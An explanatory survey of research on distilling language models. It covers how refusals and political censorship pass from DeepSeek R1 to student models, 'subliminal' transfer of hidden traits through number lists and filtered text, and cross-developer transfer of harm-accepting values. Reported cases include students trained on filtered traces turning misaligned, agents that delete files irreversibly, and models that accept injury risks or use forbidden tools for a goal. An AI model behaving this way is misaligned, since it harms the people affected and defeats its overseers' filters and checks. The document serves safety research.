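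*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested all six of R1's students in Chinese and compared them with instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models of the same sizes. On multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content, the students averaged 74.00% accuracy, against 76.17% for the comparison models. When asked risky questions directly, the students refused slightly less often (59.36% against 60.65%), and their share of responsible answers was about five points lower. But they also gave fewer harmful responses (3.13% against 5.58%).

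Individual models changed in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. Well over half of the fall in harmful responses comes from the smallest model, a maths model whose rate dropped from 15.77% to 7.13%. The two safest comparison models, Qwen's with 14 and 32 billion parameters, gave no harmful responses, while R1's students of those sizes gave them 1.30% and 0.86% of the time. Accuracy at recognising risks fell by almost ten points at 14 billion parameters but rose by seven for the smaller Llama model, which probably benefited from the Chinese text in R1's data. The published averages imply that R1 itself scored about 71% on this task, so the larger students learned from a teacher that was worse at it than the comparison models of their own size.

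The meaning of "before distillation" is uncertain here. Zhang, Lei and colleagues treat the instruction-tuned models as the students' starting points, but Yamaguchi and colleagues name plain base models for the two students they studied, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If they are right, those two students never had the comparison models' safety training, and scored lower because they didn't fully learn to refuse, not because they forgot how. They would still have learned quite a lot, since they refused nearly as many risky questions as models with safety training. Some of that could come from chatbot answers in the base models' training data, but R1's text is the more likely source.

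### Political censorship

Some refusals serve a government's interests. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts on subjects such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square protests. R1 censored all of them, while three American models did not treat them as harmful. For 97.3% of the prompts, R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, and it refused the rest.

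R1's students censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the same prompts. They had learned much of R1's skill at mathematics but almost none of its censorship. The most likely reason is that DeepSeek's 800,000 samples contained hardly any questions like these. Naseh and colleagues suspect that the samples included a few censored answers. Most of the students' rare refusals concerned Tiananmen.

To test the effect of a few more censored answers, the researchers added some about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on the result. With 10 such answers, the student censored 82% of the Taiwan questions in a fresh test. With 30, or 3% of the data, it censored 95.5%. Ten copies of one fixed refusal, each attached to a different question, led the student to censor 98.5%. Its maths and science scores did not fall much, but the censorship spread to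 other Chinese political topics, and the student began to skip its reasoning on some unrelated science questions.

Censorship was therefore easy to teach, but it needed examples. Those examples can come from a teacher that doesn't itself censor the subject. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid such subjects.

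### Why refusals are easy to gain and easy to lose

Ten examples can have such a large effect because refusals are short and similar. A model that begins with "Sorry, I can't" has more or less completed its refusal, while a solution to a hard equation may need hundreds of tokens that all fit together. Earlier research that Yamaguchi and colleagues cite found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a chat model's answer.

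A small shift in those tokens can matter a great deal. Let p be the probability that a model opens with a refusal when it receives a harmful request, and let z be the log-odds:

$$z = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

As an invented example, suppose p is 98%, so z is about 3.9. Training on harmless tasks makes helpful openings more likely. If it also lowers z by 2 for harmful requests, the model refuses 87% of them and fulfils 13%, up from 2%. If z falls by 4 instead, the model refuses less than half of them. The same arithmetic works in reverse when a developer adds refusals.

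R1's students may decide whether to refuse before they have done much reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues took prompts that the Llama student with 8 billion parameters sometimes refused and sometimes fulfilled, depending on its reasoning trace. In many cases, the first sentence of the trace determined whether it complied. The student complied in almost all of 15 attempts when it began by trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft, but always refused when it began by noting that someone was asking it how to do so. The same openings had broadly the same effect on a Qwen student of R1.

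Both students may have learned this pattern from R1. But an opening that presents the writer as the would-be thief might influence any model, whichever model it learned from. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained explicitly to reason about safety policies, behaved differently on such prompts and reached its decision more gradually over the trace.

Developers with access to a model's internals can also strengthen its refusals with little training data. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) created a teacher by adding a refusal direction to the student's own internal activations, which made it refuse everything. They then used on-policy distillation on 100 harmful prompts, limiting the loss to the 50 tokens most closely tied to refusing. Average harmful compliance in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, with little change in its general ability. Two Llama models improved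 less, one of them only from 3.75% to 3.54%.

Refusals are harder to copy for an outsider who has only a closed model's text, especially if the model refuses only in rare circumstances. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested a refusal that appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. Students inherited little of it from sampled text but could inherit substantially more from the teacher's probabilities.

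### Does distillation strip safeguards?

American companies and officials present lost safeguards as one of the main dangers of unauthorised distillation. Anthropic writes that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", and that dangerous capabilities can spread "with many protections stripped out entirely". Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, went further in an April 2026 memo reported by ASIS International, writing that distillation campaigns let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the milder claim that malicious actors may copy capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures".

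The Forum's wording fits the evidence best. Distillation doesn't change the teacher, and a new student never had the teacher's safeguards, so distillation doesn't strip them from either model. Some safeguards also can't pass through the teacher's outputs. Providers can screen prompts with separate programs and close the accounts of people who misuse a model, and a distiller copies neither. A student can pick up refusals, but mostly those that the distiller's prompts elicit and the distiller keeps in the training data. By Anthropic's account, the Chinese campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use, which would elicit few refusals. Anthropic's claim about the resulting models is a reasonable inference, since it published no tests of how often they refuse.

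"Strip" is a fairer word when the student could already refuse, as in Budathoki and colleagues' experiments. Even then, the student loses its own safeguards rather than the teacher's, and Gemma lost about as many through ordinary fine-tuning with no teacher. A developer who wants a model without refusals can deliberately remove them without using a rival's model.

A distilled model's safety also depends on what its developer does after distillation. Zhang, Lei and colleagues fine-tuned R1's students on a mix of about 50,000 safety and reasoning examples. On the same Chinese benchmark, the share of risky questions they refused rose from 59.36% to 66.92%, and harmful responses fell to 1.55%. Both figures were better than the instruction-tuned comparison models', and reasoning scores changed by no more than about five points in either direction. The extra training set was fairly small compared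 with the 800,000 examples from which the students had learned to reason.

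## How can a trait pass through data that never mentions it?

Students learn to refuse from text that contains refusals, and a few examples can be enough. But a trait can also pass from teacher to student through text that has nothing to do with it, which researchers call subliminal learning. For example, a model trained only on lists of numbers may start naming the owl as its favourite animal if the model that wrote the lists had been told to love owls. The effect can be strong when teacher and student share a base model. When they don't, traits usually pass through numbers weakly or not at all. Developers often filter a teacher's text before training on it, but filters can only remove content they can detect.

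### The owl experiment

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. A typical prompt in such experiments gives five numbers and asks for up to ten more, with at most three digits each and no other text. A program discarded every answer that broke the format. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, on the remaining lists and asked it about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

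The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. This control matters because training on any numbers might change how a model answers questions about animals.

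The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or reasoning traces for maths problems. The most worrying tests used misaligned teachers, which gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, from one such teacher's lists, but the student still became misaligned. Another teacher had become misaligned by learning to write insecure code. The researchers kept only the reasoning traces that reached the right answer and looked harmless. Students trained on these traces still gave misaligned answers, while students of ordinary teachers did not.

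Cloud and colleagues read many examples and had language models search the data for hints of the trait that the filters might have missed, but found nothing reliable. Stronger evidence against such hints is that numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 one. If the lists had contained a reference to owls that any model could understand, Qwen2.5 should have been able to learn from it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint.

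Later experiments found that students acquire more than a one-word answer. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen student trained on a haiku-loving teacher's numbers described rivers and gardens in short verses, and a pirate teacher's student introduced itself as Captain Jack. Students can also acquire skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model became better at counting letters after training on ordinary answers from a copy that had learned the skill. The change can also affect generated images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), a student trained on numbers interpreted the prompts for an image generator, which then drew the student's favourite animal more often.

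### Why a shared start helps

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student and teacher began with the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the training inputs are about.

Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters, and let Δ_T be the change that turned the starting model into the teacher. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the parameters into the resulting change in the model's outputs on the training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the loss is half the squared difference, a training step of size η changes the student's parameters by

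$$\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T$$

To see whether this change points toward the teacher, take its dot product with the teacher's own change:

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Because a squared length can't be negative, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change doesn't affect the training outputs, in which case the student doesn't move at all.

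A model with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, is enough to show how this happens. It answers an input (x₁, x₂) with w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The student and the teacher both start with parameters (0, 0), and earlier training has moved the teacher's to (1, 0). The teacher's trait is that it answers 1 to the input (1, 0), where the starting model answers 0. The student never trains on that input, only on (1, 1), to which the teacher also answers 1.

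At first the student answers 0 to the training input, so the gradient of the loss is (0 − 1) × (1, 1) = (−1, −1). A step of size 0.5 in the opposite direction takes the student to (0.5, 0.5), where it answers the training input correctly and training stops. The student now answers 0.5 to the untrained input (1, 0), so half of the trait has passed through an example that didn't test for it. It also answers 0.5 to (0, 1), although the teacher answers 0, so it has acquired something the teacher doesn't have.

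The earlier layers of a student from another model family might encode the same training input as (0, 1) but still encode the test input as (1, 0). The gradient is then (0, −1), and the same step takes this student to (0, 0.5). It answers 0 to the test input, so nothing has transferred. With more training it would reach (0, 1) and match the teacher on the training data, but it would still answer 0 to the test input.

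Intermediate cases are also possible. If the second student encoded the training input as (0.2, 1), it would answer 0.1 on the test after one step. With (−0.2, 1), it would answer −0.1, the opposite of the trait. The theorem rules out movement away from the trait when student and teacher share a start and the first step is small. It doesn't cover students that start elsewhere.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a similar guarantee for the trait itself in an idealised case where the teacher and the student each take one training step. Real training takes thousands of steps, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof covers only the student's first update. A teacher that has moved further from its starting point gives a clearer signal at first, but the student may then recover a smaller share of the teacher's change.

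In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) checked what happens later in training, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It had ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned from labelled digits. The student started with the same parameters as the teacher, but saw only images of random noise and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, where guessing would give about 10%.

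On 78% of training steps, the student's update also pointed in a direction that improved digit recognition. The alignment was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but its effect accumulated over training. When the researchers removed the aligned component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the theorem's mechanism still operates after the first step in small networks. The same test is harder to run on language models.

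### What the numbers carry

An early explanation, known as token entanglement, was that some words and numbers are linked inside a model, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers. Schrodi and colleagues tested this by training students without the linked numbers, and according to Blank and colleagues, the trait still passed. Schrodi and colleagues instead found the signal at divergence tokens, the places in a text where two versions of a teacher would have written different next words. For example, an owl-loving and a cat-loving version of the same model might agree on most of a list, but at one point one would write 384 and the other 391. Only these places give the student information about which version wrote the list.

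Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not why learning a few slightly unusual numbers should make a model prefer owls. Blank and colleagues propose an answer based on steering vectors. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed set of values that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. To find the vector for a trait, Blank and colleagues averaged the difference that the teacher's instruction made over many number prompts x:

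$$v = \text{mean}_x\big[h(\text{trait instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\big]$$

where h stands for the activations. When they removed this vector from the teacher's activations but left the instruction in place, almost none of the trait passed. When they dropped the instruction and added the vector, the trait passed. Training also shifted the student's own activations in a similar direction, and cancelling that shift removed more than half of the student's new behaviour.

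On this account, the owl vector makes the model more likely to mention owls and also slightly changes which numbers it writes, for reasons peculiar to that model. The student learns to write the altered numbers. Because the student is a copy of the same model, adding the vector is an easy way to do this, and it also makes the student prefer owls. In a different model, the same vector would not produce the same numbers. Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors, and students learned those too, although they did not correspond to any meaningful trait.

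The steering account predicts that a trait will pass only if a vector can produce it. Across 16 animals, students generally learned the ones that steering could induce (a correlation of 0.75). Four animals, including frogs and rabbits, failed both tests. But Feng, Springer and colleagues later got strong transfer for frogs and rabbits in the same Qwen model by tuning the training settings (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026). A failed transfer may therefore be due more to the training than to the trait. Blank and colleagues also acknowledge that a single vector doesn't explain the whole effect.

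*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared several explanations by measuring how a teacher with one trait changed the student's probabilities for 30 related answers. A teacher that preferred emerald, for example, raised the student's probability of "green" more than "emerald". In 75% of cases, an answer other than the teacher's trait gained the most, so tests for that exact trait can miss much of what the student inherits. Adding the teacher's steering vector to the untrained student predicted this pattern fairly well, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81. Comparing how different traits changed the teacher's numbers was somewhat less accurate, and measures based on token entanglement were mostly close to useless.

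The signal's form also seems to depend on the model. In experiments on GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, transfer fell sharply when researchers shuffled the numbers across all the answers, which suggests that order and context mattered. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that much of the transfer in Pythia, a family of small open models, survived without the original order and context. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then drew new numbers independently with the same frequencies. These artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in another family, OLMo.

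Training data may instil a trait even without a teacher. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on uniformly random numbers and estimated how each number would affect the model's favourite animal. They could change that favourite by leaving selected numbers out of the loss. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between versions of a model trained from different random seeds. This fits the idea that the links between numbers and animals are mostly accidents of training.

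### How much of the trait passes

A stronger trait in the teacher usually means more transfer, but the relationship isn't always smooth. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened two models' refusals by subtracting a refusal direction from their activations at several strengths. They then fine-tuned a copy of each original model on the weakened model's answers to harmless prompts. These answers were ordinary prose rather than numbers. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each teacher and student fulfilled.

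| Strength of the change | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 23 | 12 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 59 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.20 | 83 | 41 | 94 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 92 | 60 | 97 | 33 |

The transfer ratio is the student's rise in harmful compliance, compared with a student of the unchanged teacher, divided by the teacher's own rise:

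$$\tau = \frac{\text{student} - \text{control student}}{\text{changed teacher} - \text{unchanged teacher}}$$

At the highest strength, τ is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4) = 0.61 for Qwen and (33 − 2)/(97 − 1) = 0.32 for Llama. Qwen's students gradually became less safe, while Llama's barely changed until their teacher fulfilled nearly every request.

The control students show that harmless fine-tuning alone didn't cause the rise. But König and colleagues didn't test random changes of the same size, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the teacher's activations in any way, rather than from weakening its refusals. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were degenerate, which makes that row less reliable.

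How the teacher acquired its trait also affects how much of it the student inherits. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, teachers learned to prefer bears by training on synthetic documents. When the statements about bears came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teacher's preference was about as strong, but the student picked up much less of it. A developer that measures only the teacher's behaviour may therefore misjudge how much of a trait will pass to the student.

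How the student is trained can make an even larger difference. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen students on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. The students named the cat as their favourite animal 3% of the time when training could adjust all the parameters, and 87% of the time with the smallest version of LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small add-on. Restricting what training can adjust seems to favour a simple change that fits all the lists, such as adding one steering vector, over many small changes that fit individual lists.

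With 500,000 lists, Feng and colleagues also got strong transfer of the cat preference using full fine-tuning, so the effect doesn't depend on LoRA, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had concluded from related results. A preference for dogs took a million lists. Repeating a smaller dataset was a poor substitute for new lists. Developers often fine-tune on around a million examples, so the amounts are realistic, though a real dataset would rarely come entirely from a teacher with one deliberately implanted preference.

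### Does the student need the same base model?

Cloud and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) defends this view. It argues that a teacher turns its preference into numbers almost as arbitrarily as a random network would, so a student can recover the preference from the numbers only if its internal structure is nearly the same as the teacher's.

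Blank and colleagues' results seem to agree. They trained Qwen2.5 on number lists from OLMo 3 teachers that preferred cats, dogs or tigers, and OLMo 3 on lists from Qwen2.5 teachers with the same preferences. None of the six combinations showed clear transfer. The Qwen students named all three animals less often than before training, and the largest rise among the OLMo students was 1.3 percentage points. Traits didn't pass between different sizes of Qwen2.5 either. A student with 7 billion parameters named the cat 67.7% of the time after training on numbers from a copy of itself that preferred cats, up from 2% before. Students of four other sizes were trained on the same numbers, and none named the cat even one percentage point more often than before.

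Feng and colleagues found some transfer between model families. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on the same million lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen students named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the settings. The Llama students did so in only a few percent, but the original Llama model had never done so in 1,000 answers. They ran each setting once, but a smaller experiment with two runs per student showed the same gap.

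Tang and colleagues tested the question most systematically. A model's initialisation is the set of random parameters it has before pre-training. Some versions of Pythia share an initialisation but were trained on their data in a different order, and others have different initialisations. The researchers measured the probability each student assigned to the target animal as the next word, and compared it with the probability from control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students scored above every control and the median gain among those students.

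| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same initialisation, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different initialisation, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different initialisation and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14 | 2.5 |

Every condition produced more successes than chance would explain. Transfer also occurred between Pythia models of different sizes, and between OLMo models that differed in both initialisation and training data. Tang and colleagues conclude that none of these shared properties is necessary, which is right in the sense that transfer sometimes happens without them. But the last column covers only the students that beat every control, so a typical student from a different model gained even less than that column shows.

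"Shared initialisation" also means two different things in these studies. In the original experiment, the student started as an exact copy of the trained model from which the teacher was made. In Tang and colleagues' second row, the models shared only their random starting weights from before pre-training. The large drop from the first row to the second shows how much the rest of training matters.

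The studies used different methods, so their results conflict less than their conclusions do. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of students with many settings and measured probabilities, which can reveal shifts too small to change any answers. Their strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that had also made the students worse at language. Blank and colleagues used one training recipe and 10,000 lists per teacher, a hundredth as many as Feng and colleagues used. More data strengthens transfer within a model, so it may also strengthen transfer between models.

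Two other differences could matter. Blank and colleagues compared their cross-family students with untrained models rather than with students trained on neutral numbers. If training on numbers generally makes a model name dogs or tigers less often, that could hide a small rise caused by the teacher. They also had a language model remove lists with recognisable links to cats, such as the number 9 for a cat's nine lives. Feng and colleagues describe only a format check, so Llama may have picked up a few associations that any model could learn. Nobody has tried to settle the matter by repeating both experiments with the same filter, controls and amount of data.

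The two-parameter example allows for all of these results. Two models that encode numbers in partly similar ways would have a small overlap, like the student that encoded the training input as (0.2, 1), and a little of the trait would pass. The overlap could also depend on which model is the teacher. Tang and colleagues found that swapping the teacher and student could greatly change how much transferred, and that a model's ability to pass on a preference developed separately from its ability to acquire one. A failed transfer between one pair of models is therefore poor evidence about other pairs.

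On-policy distillation seems to pass traits between different models more easily. Tang and colleagues passed a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of them a teacher built from the other model had more effect than one built from the student's own base. But this signal is much less hidden, because the teacher's probabilities include one for "bear" at every position, even though the student's text never mentions bears. When the researchers left animal names out of the loss in a related test, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

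A company that distils a rival's closed model usually has neither those probabilities nor the rival's base model, so anything like the owl signal should reach its student weakly, if at all. This is less certain for ordinary prose, which can contain faint traces of a preference that a model from another developer can also learn.

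## Do values carry over to models from other developers?

A company that copies a rival's model usually starts from a different base model and trains on useful answers instead of lists of numbers. In several experiments from 2026, students trained in roughly this way still picked up some of their teacher's values. For example, some students trained on correct science answers became more willing to risk injuring people for a business goal, depending on which teacher had written the answers. The effect varied greatly between pairs of models and was absent in some. No published study appears to have tested the commercial case, in which a company trains its product on answers from Claude or GPT.

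### Correct answers from opposite teachers

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one to avoid harm and the other to accept it, using 22 unfinished sentences about decisions. In one example, about a change that carries a 2% chance of injury, the harm-avoiding ending has the model hold the change until the risk is gone, while the harm-accepting ending has it treat 2% as low enough to proceed. Each version learned to prefer one set of endings while the researchers pushed its internal activations toward the other set, which was meant to make the preference more robust.

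In ManagerBench, the benchmark used to measure the result, a model running some operation must choose between its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. Harm avoidance, the percentage of scenarios in which the model avoids the risk, was 50.6% for the original Qwen3-32B, 24.9% for the harm-accepting version and 56.3% for the harm-avoiding version.

All three then worked through 16,364 science and technical questions step by step. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version, including a fourth trained as a control, had answered correctly at least once. This left 6,943 questions, with one correct answer from each teacher. The three datasets had the same questions and contained no harmful requests or refusals.

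The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, none of which shares a base model with Qwen3-32B. Tang and Yen trained a separate copy of each student on each dataset, then repeated the experiment with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teacher. The table shows the students' harm avoidance.

| Teacher | Student | Before distillation | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
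|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 |
| Mistral Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 44.3 |
| Mistral Small | Granite | 24.1 | 31.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Small | Ministral | 14.0 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 16.4 |

With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, all three students followed its disposition. Across three training runs, the gap between the two Qwen2.5 students averaged 23.2 points, with a maximum of 27.7, and the gap between the two Granite students averaged 19.6, with a maximum of 23.5. The gap between the teachers was 31.4 points. The student gaps were in the same direction in every run. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer, so the Granite and Ministral results are closer to one company copying another.

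Mistral's teachers had much less influence. They differed from each other by 26.8 points, nearly as much as the Qwen3 teachers, yet the two Granite students ended up almost identical. Sharing a developer with the teachers didn't help either, since Mistral's own Ministral inherited less than Qwen2.5 did. The cause of the difference is unknown.

In one ManagerBench scenario, an AI that manages a delivery fleet can halve delivery times, but with a 5% risk of minor injuries to pedestrians. The Granite model distilled from the harm-accepting Qwen3 teacher chose the faster routes, partly because other companies already accepted such risks. The Granite model distilled from the harm-avoiding teacher listed much the same benefits and drawbacks but decided that even a 5% chance of injury was too high. Some of this second model's restraint is general caution, because even when only property was at stake,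 it chose the option that served its goal 81.7% of the time, compared with 94.7% for Granite before distillation.

On two refusal benchmarks, the teacher's disposition had no consistent effect on the students. But the teachers hardly differed on these benchmarks. The harm-accepting version of Qwen3-32B carried out 5.5% of harmful requests on one and 30.7% on the other, while the harm-avoiding version carried out 5.0% and 31.4%. So this result doesn't show that refusals are harder to pass on than other values.

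The contrast between deliberately altered teachers also poorly predicts how much an ordinary teacher would change a student. The original Qwen3-32B raised harm avoidance in all three students toward its own level, but the original Mistral teacher moved Qwen2.5 away from the teacher's own level. Some of these changes may come from training on worked solutions, regardless of who wrote them.

Most of the evidence also comes from ManagerBench, whose dilemmas resemble the ones used to train the teachers. The differences were smaller on PropensityBench, which tests whether an agent will use a forbidden tool when the approved one keeps failing. In scenarios where the Granite students used any tool, the harm-accepting teacher's student used the forbidden one 74.7% of the time, compared with 68.1% for the harm-avoiding teacher's student. Even that difference depends on how the benchmark counts unfinished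 runs. These students had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

### What carries the disposition

Tang and Yen looked for the signal in divergence tokens, the points in the text where the two teachers would choose different next words. These made up about 2% of the text. The most common were ordinary words, punctuation and formatting, and none of the forty most common for either teacher referred to harm or safety.

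When the researchers left the divergence tokens out of the loss, the gap between the Granite students was 9.5 points. Leaving out the same number of random tokens gave a gap of 26.1 points, so the divergence tokens accounted for 64% of it. For Qwen2.5, the gap was 19.6 points instead of 27.1, a reduction of 28%. The students' scores on science questions hardly changed. In earlier experiments with number lists, removing divergence tokens stopped most of the transfer, so in ordinary answers other tokens seem to carry the disposition too.

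The teachers' training may explain some of these tokens. Tang and Yen list the ten words whose divergence rates differed most between the two teachers, and eight of them appear in some form in the endings that the corresponding teacher had learned. These include "hold" and "alone" for the harm-avoiding teacher and "spread" and "round" for the harm-accepting one. The teachers probably used some of this vocabulary in their science answers too, where it may have helped pass on the disposition. A model that became cautious through ordinary safety training might leave different or fainter traces.

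Paraphrasing the teachers' answers didn't remove the signal. Before any distillation, each of the three student models rewrote all the Qwen3 teachers' answers, and new students were trained on the paraphrases. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student still avoided harm more than the other teacher's student did. The paraphrases were fairly light, at least those from Qwen2.5, which kept more than 90% of the words found at divergence tokens.

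The rewriter also influenced the student. Ministral was the least harm-avoiding of the three, and the Qwen2.5 student trained on Ministral's rewrites of the harm-avoiding teacher's answers ended up 10 points less harm-avoiding than before distillation. Someone who uses another model to rewrite a rival's text may therefore also pass the rewriter's disposition on to the student.

A student can also acquire the disposition without any text from the teacher. With on-policy distillation, the gap was 7.4 points for Qwen2.5 and 9.1 for Granite, though a company copying a closed model can seldom use this method.

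### Can later training remove it?

Developers usually train a distilled model further before releasing it, so an inherited disposition matters less if that training removes it. Tang and Yen tried preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. They used 5,000 pairs with the safer answer marked as better, and compared students of the harm-accepting Qwen3 teacher with students of the original.

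| Student | Teacher | Harm avoidance before (%) | Harm avoidance after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0 | 39.3 |
| Granite | Original | 44.7 | 72.5 |
| Granite | Harm-accepting | 28.1 | 65.5 |

The difference between teachers persisted in both models. It hardly shrank in Qwen2.5, but in Granite it fell from 16.6 points to 7.0. The Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher ended up more harm-avoiding than any student was right after distillation. In Granite, at least, later training had a larger effect than the choice of teacher.

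Fine-tuning on 5,000 safe answers, without the worse alternatives, had the opposite effect. Harm avoidance fell below 8% in all four students, and on one refusal benchmark they now fulfilled at least 60% of harmful requests. As with the students trained on o1-mini's refusals, training on safe text didn't guarantee safe behavior.

Mixing in another teacher's answers worked better. Replacing half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original Qwen3-32B's made Qwen2.5 statistically indistinguishable from a student trained only on the original's answers. For Granite, three quarters had to be replaced. A company that trains on answers from several rivals' models would probably dilute each one's influence in the same way.

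### Opinions and unsafe habits

Political and religious opinions can pass between model families too. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to answer survey questions as one of two groups would, such as Democrats or Republicans. These teachers then answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary benchmarks of language understanding, general knowledge and school maths. Small student models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families trained on those answers and then answered the survey questions.

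Let n₁ and n₂ be the number of survey questions on which a student gives the majority answer of group 1 and group 2. Its agreement with group 1 is

$$A = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

and the effect of the teacher is the difference in A between students of the two opposed teachers. This difference was positive for every student model, every kind of opinion and every source of questions, though it was smallest for Qwen.

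The opinions also passed through maths answers written out in full, so the transfer can't be explained entirely by the teacher passing on a habit of favouring certain option numbers in the survey. The students were base models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They had no training as assistants, which probably made them easier to sway than a finished product.

These results fit a broader pattern that Feng and colleagues describe, in which ordinary prose transfers preferences between model families more readily than number lists do. Later work attributes this to faint traces of meaning that filters miss.

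The evidence that unsafe behaviour in agents transfers is weaker when the developers differ. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to delete files and accounts. The model then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as listing a directory, and they discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete" or "purge". They trained student models on the remaining plans and tested them on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

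A student with the same base model as the teacher chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original Llama. In a simulation that carried out the student's commands, 33.9% of episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed. The figure was 6.4% for the original Llama and 11.2% for a control student, whose teacher had learned to handle the same tasks with reversible actions.

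When the student was Qwen2.5-7B, the rate of destructive first choices rose only from 16.2% to an average of 25.5%. The three training runs gave 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%, one of them well below the starting rate. This pair also had no control student. In Llama, plans from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks raised the rate by 15.2 points, because students trained on such short plans tended to act at once instead of investigating. The 9.3-point rise in Qwen may therefore be unrelated to the teacher's tendency to delete things. In a test with shell commands, Qwen's use of the teacher's preferred command rose much more, from 0% to 45%, but the test had only 20 tasks and again no Qwen control.

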